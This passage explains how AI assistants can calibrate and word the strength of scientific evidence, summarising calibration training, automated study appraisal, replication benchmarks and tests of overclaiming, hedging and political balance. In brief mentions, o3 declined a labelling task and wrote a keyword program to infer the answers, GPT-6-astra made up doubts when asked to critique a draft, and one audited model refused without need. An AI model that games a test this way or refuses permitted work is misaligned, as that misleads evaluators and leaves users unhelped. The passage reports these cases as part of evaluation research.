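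Earlier models sometimes underreacted to evidence instead. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave GPT-3.5 passages that pointed to wrong answers to science questions. Its accuracy fell from 67% to 57%, but its average confidence fell only from 85% to 83%. GPT-3.5 is now of historical interest, but the test is still useful because an assistant with search will also read misleading pages.

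### Training on the Brier score

Igoe and colleagues reduced these errors by training Qwen3 to get good Brier scores. The model stated a probability p and then received this reward:

reward = 1 − (p − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the direct test supported the hypothesis and 0 if it didn't. This works because the Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that a forecaster gets the best average score by stating the probability it actually believes. Suppose 70% of claims of some kind are true. The table shows the average penalty for different stated probabilities, first using the squared gap between probability and outcome, as the Brier score does, and then using the plain gap.

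| Stated probability | Squared gap | Plain gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

With the squared gap, honesty has the lowest penalty. Saying 50% costs exactly as much as saying 90%, so the rule punishes excessive caution and overclaiming equally. With the plain gap, a model would learn to claim certainty. The general formula shows why the Brier score doesn't have this problem. If a share q of the claims is true, then

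average Brier score = (p − q)² + q × (1 − q)

The model can't change the second part, so it does best by making p equal to q. It can learn to do this from thousands of individual outcomes, so nobody has to know q in advance.

The table compares the trained model, Ibis0, with the others. Calibration error is the typical gap between a model's stated probability and how often hypotheses given that probability had support.

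| Model | Brier score | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 before training | 0.334 | 0.310 | 66.1 |
| Ibis0 | 0.193 | 0.032 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.288 | 0.260 | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.239 | 75.2 |

Training nearly eliminated the calibration error and also improved the ranking. A version of Ibis0 that reasoned before answering did slightly worse, so more reasoning doesn't necessarily fix bad probabilities.

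Igoe and colleagues then trained another version on two of the three areas of biology and tested it on the third. It kept 58% to 86% of the improvement in calibration but essentially none of the improvement in telling supported hypotheses from unsupported ones. Its Brier score clearly beat 0.25 in only one of the three areas. The training had improved its general level of confidence but not its ability to recognize good evidence in a new area. The improvement in calibration may not carry over outside the benchmark either. Igoe and colleagues point out that in every area half the hypotheses had support, so a model that had only learned to stay near 50% would look better calibrated in all of them.

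The same training would be hard to repeat for social science, because each area of EDB-Bio supplied 32,000 training cases, while SCORE replicated 274 claims. A simpler option is to leave the model unchanged and rescale its probabilities with a formula that has two adjustable numbers. In EDB-Bio, this cut the untrained models' calibration error to between a fifth and an eleventh of its original size, without changing their rankings much. A few hundred replications might be enough to estimate those two numbers. But because of the reference class problem, the result would apply only to claims like those that SCORE tested.

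### Looking up the studies

An assistant that can search can judge a claim by the research behind it rather than by how it sounds. *Kurate* (Vowels and Cummins, 2026) describes a system that appraises medical papers by comparing each one with its registration and protocol. Language models extract facts such as the planned sample size and main outcome. If a fact takes interpretation, the model must link it to a passage in the documents or mark it as unavailable. The system then scores the paper on eight qualities, including statistical power and selective reporting, and gives it a grade from A to F.

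Kurate gave an A to SPRINT, a well-known trial of blood pressure targets. The researchers registered the trial in September 2010, before it began in October, and enrolled 9,361 people, more than the 9,250 they had planned. Kurate gave it full marks for preregistration and power, but took off some marks for conflicts of interest because the paper refers readers to separate disclosure forms. A reader who thinks that was harsh can see which judgement to change.

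Vowels and Cummins compared the facts Kurate extracted with experts' labels for 60 documents not used in development. Kurate matched the experts on 91% of items in trial protocols and 79% in published results. It was always right about who could take part, but it got only 63% of confidence intervals and 62% of percentages right. Some of these errors came from passages that contained several numbers, but an assistant needs correct confidence intervals and percentages to report the size of an effect and judge its precision.

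The grades are unproven because Vowels and Cummins have not yet compared them with expert judgements. Each grade is also an average, which can hide a fatal flaw. Separate checks for serious faults excluded 72 of the 280 A-grade papers from use as evidence. Kurate appraises papers one at a time, so a literature made up entirely of A-grade papers could still mislead if trials with disappointing results went unpublished.

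Other biomedical research suggests the choice of model matters. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), which covers research on cancer-causing microbes, reports that GPT-5 models came closest to experts' appraisals and smaller models fell short.

### Rerunning and repeating social science studies

An assistant can sometimes rerun a study's analysis. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Claude Opus 4.7 received the paper, one claim and the data for each of 180 studies, and wrote its own code to test the claim. It produced no usable estimate for 11 studies. It reached the original conclusion in 80% of the rest, but came within 0.05 of the original effect size (Cohen's d) in only 24%. For some studies the original data were missing and the model used data from a replication instead,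 which lowered the 24% figure.

The model and human analysts had both reanalysed 82 of the studies. The model reached the original conclusion in 95% of these and the humans in 83%, but that doesn't make the model the better analyst. Its estimates correlated with the published effects at 0.46 but with the human reanalyses at only 0.11, so it may have followed each paper's approach more closely than an independent analyst would. If so, its agreement is a good check on the paper's calculations but a weaker check on whether other reasonable analyses would give the same answer.

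*ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could carry out replications with new data, using 39 social science claims that human teams had already retested for SCORE. The models had to find suitable new data, plan the analysis, run it and decide whether the claim had replicated. Nguyen and colleagues supplied the human teams' data for the later steps, and in the main test the teams' code as well, so that a failure early on wouldn't make the model fail those steps too.

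GPT-5, the best of the four models, reached the same verdict as the human team for 77% of the claims. With only 39 claims, its true rate could be from about 62% to 87%, and answering "replicated" every time would have scored 51%. It agreed with the human teams less often when it had to write its own code. It had much more trouble finding the data. For the 19 claims that researchers could retest with data from the web, GPT-5 found at least one of the human team's sources 63% of the time, but all of them only 16% of the time. These models are now old, and newer ones may search much better, but the result shows that a model can analyse evidence competently and still miss much of the evidence it needs.

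### A procedure for an assistant with search

The assistant can combine these methods with the grading sheet from earlier:

1. Split the question into separate claims, so that a pattern and its cause get their own grades.
2. Search for recent meta-analyses of each claim. Then search for replies to them, using words such as "reanalysis", "comment" and "publication bias", and for large preregistered replications.
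3. Check online whether journals have retracted or corrected any paper that the answer depends on.
4. Fill in the grading sheet for each claim, linking every entry to a passage. Write "not found" where there is no passage, and compare every number with the source again.
5. Decide the grade once the sheet is complete. Repeat the grading with the studies in a different order, and settle any difference by returning to the passages.
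6. Write the answer from the sheet, using the sentence pattern.
7. Give the draft, without the sheet, to a fresh copy of the model. Ask which grade each sentence conveys, and correct any sentence that conveys a higher or lower grade than the sheet.

The assistant should look for replies because others may have corrected the first meta-analysis it finds. It has to check for retractions online because Thelwall found that models working from memory miss most of them. If it grades the evidence only after the sheet is complete, a single striking result is less likely to dominate the grade. Repeating the grading with the passages in a different order shows whether the order affects the grade. *GUIDE* (2026), a system for writing medical guidelines, has a similar safeguard, in which experts check the evidence when certainty ratings diverge. An assistant usually has no expert to ask, so if its grades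 differ and the passages don't settle which is right, it should tell the user that the grade is borderline.

The last step needs a narrow instruction, because a model told to criticise a draft freely may make up doubts, as GPT-6-astra did. Asking only which grade a sentence conveys makes this less likely.

Suppose a user asks whether nudges work. The assistant first finds the 2021 meta-analysis, which reports an average effect of 0.43, and would say yes if it stopped there. It then searches for replies and finds the reanalysis, the objections to both averages and the complete records of the two US government units. On the sheet, it enters "very low" for the claim that the average is about 0.43. It enters "moderate" for the claim that the average is much smaller, because that claim depends partly on how researchers correct for missing studies.

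The first draft begins, "Research shows that nudges work, although results vary." A fresh copy of the model would probably read this as a high or moderate grade for a worthwhile effect, which doesn't match the sheet. A better version is:

> On average, nudges probably change behaviour much less than published studies suggest. Two US government teams that kept records of all their trials found an average change of 1.4 percentage points. The evidence for any exact average is weak, mainly because many disappointing trials probably went unpublished. Trials of the particular nudge you have in mind would be more informative.

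### Where the steps have been tested

Researchers have tested several of the skills that this procedure needs, but in different fields.

| Skill | Test | Field | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding evidence | Nguyen and colleagues | Social science | GPT-5 found all the data needed for 16% of claims |
| Recognising retractions | Thelwall | Many fields | Three models without web access missed over 80% |
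| Extracting facts from a study | Vowels and Cummins | Medicine | 79% to 91% correct, but weaker on numbers |
| Rerunning an analysis | *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* | Social science | Same conclusion in 80% of studies |
| Weighing several results | Igoe and colleagues | Biology | Fairly good rankings, poor probabilities |
| Stating a grade from the claim alone | Tayebi Arasteh | Medicine | No better than picking at random |
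| Preserving certainty when rewriting | Belem and colleagues | Scientific findings and radiology | Certainty changed in about 40% of findings, even with instructions to keep it |

The social science tests in the table cover finding data and running analyses. The tests of appraising and weighing evidence come from medicine and biology, so their results may not carry over to social science. Kurate depends on registrations and protocols, which many older social science papers lack, so a similar system would have to mark more entries as unavailable. But finding a suitable dataset is harder than finding a published meta-analysis, so the 16% probably understates how well an assistant would do at the second step.

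Errors can also build up. If five steps each go right 90% of the time and fail independently, all five go right only 59% of the time. Linking each entry to a passage helps the assistant or the user find and correct a mistake without starting again.

The full procedure is too slow for many everyday questions. For those, the assistant can skip the second grading and cover only the claim the user most needs. It should still search for replies to the main meta-analysis, because that one search changes the answer in the nudging example.

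## Testing an assistant for overstatement and needless hedging

A developer who adopts this procedure still has to test whether the answers convey the right strength of evidence. The test requires a set of claims whose evidence people have already graded, and a way to grade how strong the wording of each answer makes the evidence sound.

### Building the reference set

The graders should fill in the grading sheet from the studies, without seeing the assistant's answers, because a fluent answer could sway them. At least two people should grade each claim separately so that the tester can report how often they agree. The set should contain about the same number of claims at each of the four levels. If most claims had strong evidence, an assistant that stated everything confidently would look well calibrated.

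At each level, the set also needs similar numbers of findings that the political left tends to welcome and findings that the right tends to welcome. Otherwise an accurate assistant could seem to favour whichever side had more of the strong findings. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) describes a similar fault in the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire in which 36 of the 62 items lean right and 20 lean left. A model that tends to agree with any statement will score right of centre even if it has no political leaning. Models' answers also changed depending on who seemed to be asking, so the tester should ask every question in a neutral voice, then repeat some in the voice of a user with obvious political views.

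Collecting existing grades is cheaper than hiring graders. Tayebi Arasteh compiled 45,134 graded clinical claims from public sources, under three grading systems. Social science has far fewer graded claims to collect, and "low" may not mean the same thing in different systems.

Mistakes in the reference set can look like mistakes by the assistant. In one trivia question in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), the answer key credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles, so the model's correct answer of eight counted as a confident error. Fixing a few such cases raised measured accuracy by three points for one model and four for another. A tester should therefore recheck claims where the assistant and the graders disagree, along with a sample where they agree. Rechecking only the disagreements would tend to correct errors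 that hurt the assistant's score and miss those that helped it.

### Reading a grade off the wording

Coders who don't know the reference grades then read each answer and record how strong it makes the evidence sound, from 1 (very low) to 4 (high). In the standard wording described earlier, "the evidence is very uncertain" conveys level 1, "may" level 2, "probably" level 3 and a plain statement level 4. If an answer never addresses the claim, the coders should record that separately instead of rating it.

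People don't fully agree about how confident a text sounds. In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024), Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues had 14 coders rate the assertiveness of 800 texts, and a typical coder's ratings correlated at about 0.7 with the average. Several people should therefore code each answer, at least in a sample large enough to check an automated coder. Ghafouri's team trained a version of GPT-4o on the ratings, and its error was less than half that of earlier automated methods. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) instead shows several models phrases that people have already rated, then averages the models' scores.

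These tools measure how sure a text sounds, but the test needs to measure how strong the text makes the evidence seem. "The evidence for this is very weak" is assertive but conveys level 1, and a program trained to detect assertiveness might score it near the top of the scale. Anyone who uses such a tool should check it on plain descriptions of weak evidence.

### Why one score is not enough

Suppose the set has 100 claims, 25 at each level. An assistant that always writes "may" conveys level 2 for every claim, so it overstates the evidence for the 25 claims at level 1 and understates it for the 50 at levels 3 and 4. Its errors at the four levels are 1, 0, 1 and 2, which average 1.0. The table compares it with two other assistants.

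| Wording | Overclaims | Underclaims | Average error, in levels | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "May" for every claim | 25% | 50% | 1.0 | 50% |
| "Probably" for every claim | 50% | 25% | 1.0 | 50% |
| "Probably" for levels 1 and 2, a plain statement for levels 3 and 4 | 75% | 0% | 1.0 | 83% |

The last column measures discrimination, which is how often the better-supported claim got the stronger wording across all pairs of claims with different reference grades. Ties in wording count as half.

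All three assistants have the same average error, but they need different fixes. The one that varies its wording overclaims most, but is also the only one that helps readers tell strong claims from weak ones. Its developer could halve its average error by weakening each phrase one step, from "probably" to "may" and from a plain statement to "probably". This kind of substitution would not help an assistant that uses one word for everything. A tester should therefore report overclaiming, underclaiming and discrimination separately.

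*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) audited a widely used model that runs on people's own devices. The model confidently made things up where it should have been cautious and refused where it had no need to, and its confidence scores didn't distinguish good answers from bad. By contrast, in a small test on biographies, *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* found that a model's confidence ranked true claims above false ones 88% of the time, but still averaged 83% for the false ones. The test included only five false claims, so these figures are rough.

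A set of 100 claims is also fairly small. If an assistant overclaims on 25 of them, its true rate could be from about 18% to 34%. A set this size is enough to detect frequent overclaiming, but comparing left-leaning and right-leaning findings at each level would take several hundred claims.

### Tests against expert grades

The IPCC's reports give a confidence level for many of their statements, which makes them another ready-made set of graded claims. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, collected 8,094 of these statements, removed the labels, and asked models to restore them for a test sample of 300. The options were low, medium, high and very high, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

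Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model working from memory, was right 48.7% of the time, compared with 36.2% for three college-educated people who weren't climate experts. Most models overestimated the experts' confidence, particularly for statements labelled low or medium confidence. Longer reasoning made Gemini 2.5 Flash more overconfident, and at the longest setting it was no more accurate than with no reasoning.

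The results also show that a model with little average bias can still be inaccurate. Gemma 2B, a very small model, had almost no overall bias because its overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. It was 0.01 levels too high on average, compared with 0.07 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it was right on only 34% of the statements.

With web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose to 89.3%. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that models mainly lack access to evidence. But the IPCC's reports are online with their confidence labels, so the model may sometimes have found the label instead of judging the evidence. A reference set for an assistant with search has to stay unpublished, and its claims shouldn't be copied word for word from reviews that state a grade.

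The wording of a claim can also reveal its grade. OpenAI's o3 declined to label all 300 statements and eventually wrote a short program that searched for words such as "suggest" and "very likely". The program was right 40.7% of the time, better than the three people. Testers can prevent this by writing every claim in the same plain style.

In *CalBrief*, Fu, Kang and Zhao (2026) came closer to what an assistant does by having models draw conclusions from several papers at once. They assembled 16 packages of related AI papers and 96 conclusions about them. The labels, all checked by people, rated the evidence as moderate for 61 conclusions and weak for 35. The labelling rules didn't lower a claim's grade just because it was narrow.

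The researchers also built a program that organised the evidence and graded it by fixed rules. The program downgraded 59 of the 61 moderate conclusions and matched the human label on only 3% of the whole set. Answering "moderate" every time would have matched 64%. The rules treated missing evidence for a broader claim as a weakness in the narrower claim being graded. For example, "this method did better on this test" doesn't need evidence from everyday use, but the program could mark it down for lacking it. The grading sheet in this reference is also a set of explicit rules, so anyone who uses it should check for the same fault.

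Models that simply read the papers and chose a label did better, but the best, Kimi-K2.6, matched only 69%. When Fu and colleagues added "uncertain" and "insufficient evidence" to the options, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash all used them often, and their scores fell by more than half. Part of that fall came from the scoring method, because no conclusion in the set had either label and using one always counted as an error. When the researchers counted both labels as "weak", Claude Sonnet did better than it had with two options, but the other models did not. People who code an assistant's answers should therefore use the same levels as the graders.

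People may not be able to grade reliably on four levels. Two annotators agreed on all 12 strength labels they both checked, but with so few labels their true rate of agreement could be as low as about 75%. Fu and colleagues used only two levels, partly because people had agreed poorly on other fine distinctions. A tester who finds poor agreement with four levels could merge low with very low and still measure both overstatement and needless hedging.

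### Asking the same question ten times

An assistant should convey the same strength of evidence each time someone asks about the same finding. In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT 719 hypotheses from business journals and asked whether the research had supported each one. According to *Artificial intelligence struggles to consistently evaluate scientific facts* (Petrova, 2026), they submitted each prompt ten times in 2024 and ten times in 2025. In 2025, the model gave the same answer all ten times for 73% of the hypotheses. For some, it answered "true" five times and "false" five times.

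GPT-3.5 correctly judged whether research had supported a hypothesis 76.5% of the time in 2024, and GPT-5 mini did so 80% of the time in 2025. But GPT-5 mini was right about only 16.4% of the unsupported hypotheses. Its overall accuracy could reach 80% only if at least 76% of the hypotheses were supported. Answering "true" every time would therefore have scored at least 76%, so the model did barely better than that, if at all. *Unstable Intelligence* reports a chance-adjusted accuracy of 60%, which is too generous because it assumes that guessing would be right half the time.

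An assistant that always answered "true" would also be perfectly consistent, so consistency is only useful alongside the other measures. The study also counted each hypothesis as true or false according to one paper, and a single result can't show how strong the evidence is. But a tester can easily reuse its method by asking about each claim ten times in fresh conversations and reporting how often the coded level changes.

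### Searching for overclaims automatically

A fixed set can miss topics that nobody thought to include. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) had one model search for topics on which another overclaims. Gemini 3.5 Flash proposed a kind of disputed topic, wrote 20 questions about it (such as whether seed oils cause inflammation), and put them to GPT-4o mini. A program then counted the answers with no hedging words. If these made up significantly more than 33% of the answers, the topic was considered a problem.

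A search like this tests many topics, so some will look bad by chance. To account for this, the method treats each topic as a series of bets, starting with one dollar and betting that the model leaves out hedges more than a third of the time. Large winnings over several rounds are strong evidence that it does, and the program reports only topics with winnings high enough to keep the expected share of false alarms to at most 10%. The program reported about 12 patterns per run, and nearly all of them reappeared with 100 new questions. Asking GPT-4o mini to describe its own habits produced 7.5 patterns per run, of which fewer than one held up on average.

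The recheck confirms that the hedging words are missing but doesn't test whether the answers needed them. An answer that says "The evidence for this is weak" could count as overconfident, while a paragraph that says "may" about a well-established finding would pass. Madras and colleagues also chose the 33% limit by assuming that a well-calibrated model would hedge on at least two-thirds of disputed questions. The method is still good for finding topics for people to grade. A developer could also reverse it to look for settled findings that a model hedges, which this experiment did not do.

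### What tests of political balance miss

AI companies already test whether their models treat political sides alike. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. One pair, for example, asks for an essay defending Democratic healthcare policy and an essay defending Republican healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each pair of answers on whether they were equally helpful and detailed, whether they acknowledged opposing views, and whether the model refused. Among the models tested, all now old, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

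Using a company's own model to grade its competitors is an obvious weakness. As a check, Anthropic also used GPT-5 as the grader. GPT-5 and Anthropic's model agreed on 92% of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. But two models can agree and both be wrong. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer hadn't engaged with the request at all.

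OpenAI wrote about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, that ranged from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. A model scored each answer on five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, offering political opinions of its own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. Bias scores were about 30% lower for the GPT-5 models than for earlier ones. Angry liberal questions drew more bias than angry conservative ones.

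Neither test compares an answer with the evidence. Suppose the evidence on rent control and on hiring discrimination is moderate, as in the earlier example. An assistant would be balanced if it said "some studies suggest" about both findings, which understates them, or "research proves" about both, which overstates them. Anthropic's grader also looks for evidence of similar strength in the two answers, so a model could lose marks for accurately reporting that research supports one side better. A newer test in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) scores the asymmetry between answers on a left-leaning and a right-leaning topic from 0 to 2, but it doesn't compare the answers with the evidence either.

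*Polistemics* (2026), a test of how models relay German and Dutch parties' positions, gives a reason to measure accuracy and balance together. Models treated the German parties almost equally when they had good information, but gaps appeared when the information was missing or inconclusive. The gaps came mainly from poor calibration and unfaithfulness to the sources, with little from partiality, so a test of tone alone could have missed most of them.

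A tester can use the reference set to measure both overstatement and needless hedging. For each claim, the tester subtracts the reference level from the level the answer conveyed, then averages the results separately for left-leaning and right-leaning findings. An average of −1 for both groups means that the assistant is balanced but too cautious. Averages of +0.5 for left-leaning findings and −0.5 for right-leaning findings mean that it favours the left, even though its overall average is zero.

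Some of the political gap may be ordinary inconsistency. *Poli-Bias* (2026), which swaps the countries in legally equivalent conflicts, checks for this by also rewording the opening sentence without swapping the countries. A tester can do the same with social science questions and take a political gap seriously only if it is clearly larger than the changes from rewording alone.

### When the graders disagree

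The most serious objection to these tests is that experts don't agree on how to grade a contested finding. Neumark and Dube might give different grades to the claim that minimum wages eliminate few jobs. If the tester adopts one side's grade, an assistant that leans towards the other will appear wrong. Even the IPCC's labels are, as Lacombe and colleagues put it, a "moving target", because experts revise them as evidence arrives.

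One solution is to test only the parts of a question on which graders widely agree. For mating preferences, the test would keep the differences found in surveys but might drop what causes them. The resulting scores are easy to defend, but they are little help in judging how an assistant handles the disputed parts, where it most needs to get its wording right. Fewer of these parts have to be dropped than it might seem, because people who disagree about a claim may still agree on how strong the evidence for it is. An evolutionary psychologist and a role theorist could both accept that comparisons between countries are weak evidence about causes.

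Another option is to keep the disputed claims and score each answer against the whole spread of expert grades. The table shows the average distance between an answer and ten experts' grades for two imaginary claims.

| Level the answer conveys | Two experts say low, five moderate, three high | Five experts say very low, five high |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 2 (low) | 1.1 | 1.5 |
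| 3 (moderate) | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 (high) | 0.9 | 1.5 |

Scoring answers by their distance from the experts' ratings works well for the claim with the ordinary spread, where "moderate" scores best and "high" scores only slightly worse. It fails when experts split into two camps, because every answer gets the same score. Squaring the distances would make this worse, because the middle levels would score best even though none of the ten experts chose them. For a claim like that, the coders should record whether the answer reports the split and explains it. The method also rewards agreement with the experts, who may all be wrong, and the result depends on whom the tester invites, as in any expert survey.

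The tester can avoid relying on expert opinion by asking the assistant to forecast replications that nobody has run yet. The assistant gives the probability that a particular study will find a specified result, and the tester waits for the outcome and calculates the Brier score. The answer can't be in the training data, and no grader's politics can affect the score. But replications are slow and expensive, they mainly test whether a pattern recurs, not what causes it, and researchers can't rerun a policy change such as a minimum-wage increase on request. Forecasts also test only the assistant's probabilities, so coders still have to check that its prose matches them.

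The layers that graders agree on are the best basis for the main scores, because they allow a large set of test claims and cover both overstatement and needless hedging. Disputed claims can have a separate score based on how much the grades vary. Forecasts suit a smaller group of claims that researchers already plan to replicate, and can also test the graders. If claims the graders rated high replicate no more often than those they rated low, the tester should distrust the reference grades before blaming the assistant.
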